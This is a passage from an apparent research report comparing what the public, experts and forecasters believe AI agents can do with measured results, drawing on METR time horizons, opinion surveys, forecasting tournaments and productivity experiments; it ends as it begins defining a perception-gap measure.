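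METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success is about 12 times OpenAI's implied horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the models, since METR's figure is for the best public models in November, while OpenAI's researchers were using a range of models in October. Whom the task-length estimates are based on may matter more, since METR measures how long newcomers need.

The two results may agree if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project. Work that METR puts at 27 hours might take such a researcher 1.5 to 5.4 hours, and OpenAI's figure of 2 hours 13 minutes falls within that range. The conversion is based on a small set of repairs, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, a difference in familiarity could explain the gap without an error by either METR or OpenAI.

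The choice of tasks also complicates the comparison. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, so their horizons would overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. OpenAI researchers may avoid requests they expect to fail, which would also make the internal horizon too long, or they may save agents for the hardest problems, which would make it too short. The published success rates can't separate these effects.

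Naam can't rule out that Anthropic's agents are far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google, and criticises Anthropic for publishing too little. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

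Forum user Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so a speed-up close to twofold at Anthropic should be visible at OpenAI too. Yet the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had almost levelled off while the use of AI soared. Epoch AI's October scores support the premise that the two companies' models are similarly good, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169. But the scores cover only models available for testing, and METR's estimate concerns how fast models improve, so neither measures how long a task Anthropic's agents can finish.

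Naam's point about reliability is the best supported. Inside OpenAI, someone who wanted an agent to succeed without help 80% of the time would have had to choose tasks of about 15 minutes. The ratio of 33 is much less certain because it reflects unclear requests, grading errors and different ways of estimating human time as well as the agents' weaknesses, and nobody has published the data needed to separate these factors.

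## What the public believes, and which systems those beliefs come from

OpenAI's researchers learn what agents can do by giving them work every day, but most people have never given an agent a task. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that this leaves their opinion of AI out of date.

According to Karpathy, many people tried the free version of ChatGPT some time in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes and formed their opinion of AI from it. Videos of its voice mode getting easy questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, seemed to confirm that opinion. Meanwhile, people who paid for Codex or Claude Code could watch an agent finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks.

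The biggest gains have come in programming, mathematics and research, so someone who spends $200 a month on the best model but uses it for searches, writing and advice won't notice much improvement. Karpathy said the gains are concentrated in these areas because programs are easy to check automatically, which helps in training, and because AI companies put their effort into the technical work that businesses pay most for. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, had also argued in February that people who judge AI by free chatbots underestimate it.

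Even if all this is true, the conclusion that most people underestimate agents also depends on people judging AI in general by the version they know. Someone who has only used a free chatbot may have read about Codex, or may assume that the expensive version is much better. And if the gains are mainly technical, as the second half of the argument claims, a teacher who sees little improvement in AI's lesson plans may be right about lesson plans and wrong only about software.

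### How many people have used an agent

Karpathy is right about what most people use. Nearly half of US adults use AI chatbots, most often to look up information, according to the Axios article *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. It also reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about 6%. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found that 57% of respondents used generative AI for personal purposes, but only about one in five used it for work.

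Far fewer people use agents. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* describes a study of Codex users by OpenAI and researchers at three universities. Among consumers who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Together with the subscriber figures, this suggests that at most about a fifth of paying subscribers had tried it. Among users at organisations outside OpenAI, the share who had used Codex was around 17%, up from almost zero in August 2025.

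These figures leave out Claude Code and every other company's agents, so the share of people who have used any agent must be higher. But it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

The few consumers who use Codex use it heavily. Codex produced 16.5% of the text that individual users got from ChatGPT and Codex combined. If that figure and the 1% describe the same people, the average Codex user got at least about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. In a sample of individual Codex users, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take an experienced person over half an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take over eight hours. An AI model estimated those times based on what people requested, and Codex may not have completed all of that work.

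People who do the same job can have very different experiences with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in American workplaces as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use it for many tasks, but within most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers do.

Agents are also spreading beyond programmers. Axios reports that people who aren't employed as developers are the fastest-growing group of Codex users, although software is still the main use. In Claude Code, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). More people outside technical fields can therefore judge agents from their own experience.

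### What beginners see

Two people using the same agent can get quite different results. The Claude Code study covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating didn't depend on programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and can spot the case it gets wrong.

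The strictest measure counted a session as a success only if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices met that standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28–33%. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for the other users, so novices failed outright almost three times as often. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices failed without writing any code, compared with 5–7% of the other users.

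Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, of similar value, so experts choosing easier tasks doesn't fully explain the difference. But the rating of the user's expertise and the session's result come from the same transcript. Among other signs of expertise, Claude looked at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user might look like a novice because the session went badly, which would exaggerate the effect of expertise.

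Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached the strict standard in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. This is evidence against the idea that only technical professionals can see what the best agents do. The accountants and lawyers who choose to use Claude Code are probably more interested in technology than most of their colleagues, but their results suggest that not knowing how to program is a smaller obstacle than never having tried an agent.

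In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try an agent for the first time. Most of them often used chatbots. They used either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, two agents that can control a web browser. Each person did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

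Some participants expected too little of the agent and thought they had to give it one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. One person planned to supply the source material for a slide deck and was surprised when the agent did the research and produced a deck that "would've taken me weeks". Other participants overestimated the agent. One thought Operator could make slides by itself, but it needed an outside program and kept asking the user to sign in to Google Slides. Another participant felt that requests like this handed the work back to the user.

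Trying an agent didn't always give people a more accurate view of it. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator tended to freeze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed the website or themselves. Participants judged the agent generously even when tasks failed, perhaps because the experience was new.

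First impressions also depended on the product. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, people who made slides gave Manus an average of 90.6 and Operator 69.8, while people who planned a holiday gave Manus 78.0 and Operator 88.8. The study found both overestimates and underestimates of the agents among people who already knew chatbots well, but it can't show how common either is among first-time users, because each average comes from only 10 to 13 people and the researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do.

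### What Americans think AI can do today

Usage figures show which systems people know, but not what they believe. For Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov asked how well "an AI tool or application" could perform each of 14 workplace tasks at the time.

Three quarters of respondents said AI was at least as good as humans at research, the highest share for any task. The lowest was 44%, for service and support. The totals include people who answered "don't know", so the shares among those with an opinion were higher.

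Whether the 75% of people who think AI matches humans at research are too many depends on what they took "research" to mean. If they meant finding and summarising information, their view was reasonable. If they meant the work of a professional researcher, their view went well beyond the evidence, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised everything the best models produced in its test almost a year later. Either way, the answer doesn't suggest that the public thinks of AI as a toy. But the question didn't mention agents, and the share of people who hold a belief can't be compared directly with a success rate.

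Opinions are lower when the question is about a whole job. Pew Research Center (2025) asked US workers in September 2025 how much of their work AI could do. Among those who used AI for little or none of their job, or hadn't heard of people using it at work, the answers were as follows:

| How much of their job AI could do | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1% |
| Most | 3% | 4% |
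| Some | 27% | 32% |
| Not much | 27% | 29% |
| None | 18% | 17% |
| Not sure | 3% | 2% |
| Hadn't heard of AI use at work | 21% | 15% |

Awareness grew, but the share who thought AI could do most or all of their job hardly changed, even though the time horizon of leading models more than quadrupled between December 2024 and August 2025. Workers may not have noticed the progress, or AI's ability to do longer software tasks may not have changed how much of their job it could do. For example, a bus driver who answered "none" both times was probably right.

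Claude users give much higher figures. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a survey of them that began in April. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports the answers of about 9,700 people. About 33% thought AI could handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% put it at between 60% and 90%, and about 4% thought Claude could already do their entire job. The headline is a little too strong, because many of the 33% may have meant less than half, so the share who think AI can do at least half of their work is somewhere between 18% and 51%.

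Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the 5% of workers in Pew's survey who said "most" or "all". People who use AI a lot may know more about it, which would fit Karpathy's argument. They may also use it a lot because it suits their jobs better. And the two surveys were more than half a year apart, and the models improved in that time. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because neither compared a worker's answer with a test of AI on that worker's tasks.

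### The public and Anthropic's staff

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the public and people who work with the best models largely the same questions. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff from every department.

The survey described eight tasks, from everyday emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. According to an account in Korean by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but disagreed about how it will develop.

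If the public and Anthropic's employees do hold similar views of what AI can do now, that counts against Karpathy's claim. The employees work with agents every day, so the two groups should disagree if the public hadn't noticed what agents can do. However, the similarity isn't among the four key findings that Sacher and colleagues list, and it could arise even if the public isn't well informed. Nearly everyone can agree that AI writes emails well, and asking whether AI matches a professional doesn't measure how long a task an agent can finish or how often it succeeds. The analysis also left out the 12–21% of US adults who answered "don't know" to a question. If those people knew the least about AI, the remaining sample would look better informed than the country is.

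The groups were much further apart on other questions:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US figure: people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of own working hours AI could do by 2030 (US figure: people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |

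The 39% also leaves out people who said they didn't know. If they were 12–21% of adults, only 31–34% of all adults expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The figure isn't very stable, and it rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 people. Both samples came from an online panel that people sign up for, so they exclude adults who don't use the internet.

Only the question about time saved concerns the present, and the staff reported large savings more than twice as often as the other group. This qualifies the finding that the groups agree about today's AI. Two people can agree that AI can write a program, even if one saves ten minutes by copying code from a chatbot and the other saves a day by leaving the job to an agent. Karpathy had this kind of difference in mind. But each person described their own tools and tasks, so both groups could be reporting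 their experience accurately.

Beliefs about time savings also account for much of the disagreement about the economy. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the US growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Park reports that beliefs about time savings contributed more to that difference than any other set of answers. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

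None of these differences is a perception gap as defined earlier, because the staff's answers aren't measurements. Anthropic's employees know its models well, but their company's success depends on AI becoming very capable, and many of them probably joined because they already expected that. Nobody can check their predictions for 2030 yet. The questions about people's own work concern different jobs in the two groups, so a nurse who says 20% and a programmer who says 80% may both be right.

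Most of this evidence comes from the United States. About 23,000 people from 146 countries answered a shorter version of the survey on Anthropic's website, but they chose to visit the site and take a quiz about AI, so they don't represent the public of any country. The German survey described at the start was about the next ten years rather than today's AI. We don't yet know how Americans' beliefs about today's AI compare with those of people elsewhere.

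### Tasks that seem to need a mind

Some people may doubt AI's abilities for reasons unrelated to which version they have used. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about whether AI could have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. One question asked which of 13 demanding tasks AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had such experiences.

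For every task, a larger share of the public than of the researchers said experience was necessary. The difference was largest for acting as a fair judge (61% against 33%) and working as a therapist (68% against 43%). It was smallest for developing a scientific theory (31% against 25%).

The public's median estimate of the probability that AI had any experiences at the time was 5%, and the researchers' was 1%. Someone who believes that a good therapist must have feelings, and that AI has none, has to conclude that AI can't match one, however well it scores on a test. A demonstration of the latest paid model wouldn't change that person's mind.

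The survey had no question about whether AI could do any of these tasks, so it can't show how many people reason this way. If many do, they probably underestimate AI more for therapy and judging than for science or software. Karpathy would expect the opposite, because on his account the public has missed the most in technical fields.

### Worry is a different question

Pollsters ask people how they feel about AI far more often than what they think it can do. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. According to Axios, Pew found that 63% said the same, and that only 16% expected AI to benefit society over the next 20 years.

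A person might say "too fast" because agents look capable enough to take people's jobs. Another might say it because companies keep adding unreliable chatbots to products that worked well before. The poll counts these answers together, even though only the first person thinks AI is very capable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a third attitude, in which people find AI only slightly useful in daily life but are frightened of where it is heading.

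Fear of job losses can also be a misleading measure of how capable people think AI is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. In the German survey, though, the experts rated developments in AI as more likely than the public did. Experts may expect AI to be more capable and still expect people to find other work.

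Comparing people by how much they use AI doesn't clarify how worry about AI relates to beliefs about its capability. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, against 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that daily users may have learned to work alongside AI, or may have seen its limits. Seeing its limits would lead them to think AI less capable, but people who have learned to work alongside it could be less worried even while thinking it more capable than before. Worry was also nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

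Across the 14 tasks in the same survey, people were more willing to have AI involved in work they thought it did well. But even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI in their own jobs. A poll about willingness could therefore help rank tasks by how well people think AI does them, but it would be a poor guide to how well they think AI does any particular task.

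### Reasons to expect too much

Much of what people hear about AI comes from companies that want to sell it. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) complain of three years of relentless claims, including predictions that AI will eliminate half the workforce within a decade and that AGI, usually meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will arrive by 2027. A manager who believes these predictions may well expect too much of the agents on sale today.

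News of breakthroughs can also lead people to overestimate agents. Agents have produced huge software rewrites and mathematical proofs, but someone who has never used an agent hasn't seen its ordinary failures. The lack of experience that Karpathy blames for underestimation can therefore also cause overestimation, depending on whether a person has been watching videos of a chatbot's mistakes or reading about agents' successes.

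Advertising can lower expectations as well as raise them. To find out what companies promise, Shome and colleagues collected 102 products marketed as AI agents or something equivalent. They didn't require that a product be able to act on its own over several steps, because ordinary customers may not know the difference, and some of the products were closer to recommendation services. A customer who finds one of these useless may conclude that agents don't work, despite never having used one.

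A group can also overestimate at one time and underestimate at another. According to *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, US businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted, then briefly adopted it faster.

The same person can underestimate agents at one kind of work and overestimate them at another, because agents' success rates vary so much between kinds of work. At OpenAI, the rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. Someone who guessed 50% for both would have been 29 points too low on the first and 25 points too high on the second. These errors average −2 points, so reporting only the average in a survey would make this person look almost perfectly informed.

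## Predictions about AI compared with results

Surveys rarely check people's beliefs about AI against results, but a few researchers have recorded predictions and then measured what happened. The direction of the error depends on what people were judging. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Programmers and chatbot users have overestimated how much time AI saves them, and people guessing how a model will do on unfamiliar questions have erred in both directions.

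### The 2022 tournament

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows how likely each group thought it was that AI systems would achieve four results that they later did achieve.

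| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' estimates. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

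The forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

A comparison group of educated members of the public was only about as accurate as a forecaster at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The group's score covers climate and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so it doesn't show that the public expected too little of AI.

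### Experts and the public on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports all three groups' predictions of METR's 80% time horizon, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours.

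| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year, and the other two groups' forecasts were less than half an hour above the estimate.

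Over this short period, the public's forecasts were almost as accurate as the experts', but the groups differed much more about later years. The public's two medians imply one doubling in the last eight months of 2026, followed by doublings that take more than seven years each. The experts' medians imply later doublings of roughly three years, which is still far slower than anything METR has measured. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, but both groups seem to have expected the recent pace to end soon.

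Members of the public have also changed their minds less than experts and superforecasters. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

Experts have been too cautious about mathematics as well. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was 60% by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues, *Wave 2*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had helped to find (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's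 most famous problem*, Understanding AI). The next day, the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given about a 5% chance of a solution by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026, several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

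### Cotra's forecast and its correction

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher figure because recent growth might have been faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40 hours.

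Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time and ten months of progress remained. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

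METR's best estimate of the time horizon in November was 27 hours, close to the January forecast and far below the revised one. METR used new, harder tasks, so the horizon on the kind of task Cotra had in mind is still uncertain. But the January forecast may have been about right and the revised one too high. One surprising result with a range of 5 to 66 hours was weak evidence for such a large revision.

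Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific achievements, giving five an 80% chance of coming true in 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of August 13, with help from two AI models. Three of the 80% predictions had come true or probably come true: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad. Only one of the 20% predictions came close, which was writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI had found proofs that were good enough, but people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a top journal.

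Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. But organising a 100-guest wedding was still far out of reach, and Cotra wasn't sure that an agent could manage a child's birthday party. Both involve many steps and other people, and Cotra blamed agents' unreliability and poor judgment for the lack of AI-planned weddings. Cotra also notes choosing milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether progress in 2026 was faster than expected, depending on whether they judged agents by proofs or by party planning.

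### Where forecasters guessed too high

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what happened that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so this group should have been more likely than most to overestimate progress.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
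|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

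Forecasters were too optimistic about software repairs, too pessimistic about hacking and computer tasks, and almost exactly right about the other two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, they overreacted after OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25% in a month, and the median forecast went from about 30 points too low to about 10 points too high.

Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Their largest underestimate was for revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell inside only 58% of the ranges for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

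Forecasters therefore do not always overestimate AI's economic effects. US businesses have also both overestimated and underestimated their own future AI adoption. However, revenue measures only what customers pay, and customers may overestimate how much time a tool saves them. Economists and AI researchers greatly overestimated how much time AI would save a group of programmers.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

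*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's best-known experiment, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they planned to make, taking about two hours each on average. For every task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

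The table converts the results into minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| AI researchers' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction before starting | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after finishing | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts all four estimates. The programmers believed they had sped up, even though the slowdown was calculated from working times they had recorded themselves. They did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

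Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They stress that the result may not apply elsewhere. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The trial also measured how long people took with AI, not what AI could do alone. A programmer can lose time with a capable tool by giving it the wrong jobs or checking its work too slowly.

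The trial's results date from early 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning programmers' working time by 18%, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both ranges include zero.

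METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

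As people come to value AI more, the experiment loses more of the tasks and participants that would show the largest benefit. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that programmers have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most, even if they misjudge its average benefit.

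By mid-2026, some workplaces were reporting much larger gains. Anthropic said its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output there, assuming each line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. If the calculation is right, agents cut the time each piece of work takes at Anthropic by more than half, a larger saving than the 38% that AI researchers wrongly predicted in 2025.

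### Small tasks and wasted minutes

People who use chatbots for everyday tasks also overestimate how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people and 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from no saving. On the easier versions of the tasks, people who used AI took 10 seconds longer than those who didn't.

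Participants predicted their unaided speed well but underestimated how long they would take with the chatbot. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average. This mistake doesn't show that they overrated the chatbot's ability, since a person can correctly expect it to add 27 and 56 and still overlook how long the question takes to type.

Practice with AI didn't correct the error in an experiment by Yu and colleagues. Some people did two tasks with AI and others did them alone, and then everyone chose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had already used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. Karpathy's argument depends on people learning what AI can do by using it, but in this experiment brief use made their beliefs about time savings less accurate. However, doing two quick tasks is very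 different from working with an agent for months.

### Guessing from one answer to another

Nobody can test a model on every question before relying on it, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people do this the human generalization function. It is written b(x | x′, f), and it gives how likely a person thinks model f is to get question x right, once that person has seen the model's answer to question x′.

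To measure how seeing one answer changes what people expect of a language model, researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them an answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate for the first. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard benchmarks. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy is unlikely to affect what people expect in arithmetic. People changed their estimates more often after seeing wrong answers than right ones.

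Because of these habits, a better model can give its users worse results. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets every answer right. A user who sees B succeed at advanced calculus trusts it with basic calculus too. If that user asks ten questions of each of the three kinds, B gets 20 out of 30 right, an error rate of 33%.

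Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with people's expectations, as predicted by a small language model trained on the survey. GPT-4 matched expectations best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model when at least 50% sure of its answer, but worst (0.379) for a user who must be 99% sure. They conclude that stronger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

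The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and Vafa and colleagues sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so the order of the models could be due to chance. The scores imply that people would have given every model a slightly better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

GPT-4's two scores together suggest that people would have expected it to succeed about 60% of the time overall. It had scored 86.4% on MMLU, which supplied many of the questions. People probably underestimated GPT-4 on average but trusted it too much on the questions it failed. They didn't know which model they were judging, so they couldn't have expected more from GPT-4 than from a weaker one.

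### Treating AI like a person

One reason for such errors is that people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems. When the human failure rate was 10 percentage points higher, participants expected ChatGPT's success rate to be about 3 points lower.

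On the same test, people expect too much of the model on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They also lose more confidence when it fails an easy problem, although for this model that was no worse a sign than failing a hard one. The videos Karpathy mentioned, of ChatGPT getting easy questions wrong, could mislead viewers in the same way.

In a further experiment, people repeatedly assigned problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether each choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants gave everything to AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as an anonymous "black box". The mistake made only a small difference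 to the expected results. With ten problems of each kind, giving everything to AI would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

Strange errors can also make people less likely to use a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that usually gave good advice. Some answers were understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were bizarre, such as recommending baby food in response to the same question. Both kinds were equally unhelpful, but 49% of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

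An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Participants also overestimated AI relative to themselves.

Agents may be even harder to predict. *PredictaBoard* (2025) cites a finding that people couldn't reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent. An agent that shops or books travel also has to choose what its user would have chosen. Penn Today reports a 2025 study by the economist Kevin He in which people overestimated how often AI would do this. None of these experiments tested ordinary people's estimates of how often a current agent would finish a particular multi-step task by running that agent on the task.

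## How to measure the gap between belief and capability

The perception gap for one task is the success rate people believe in (b) minus the success rate testers measure (m):

gap = b − m

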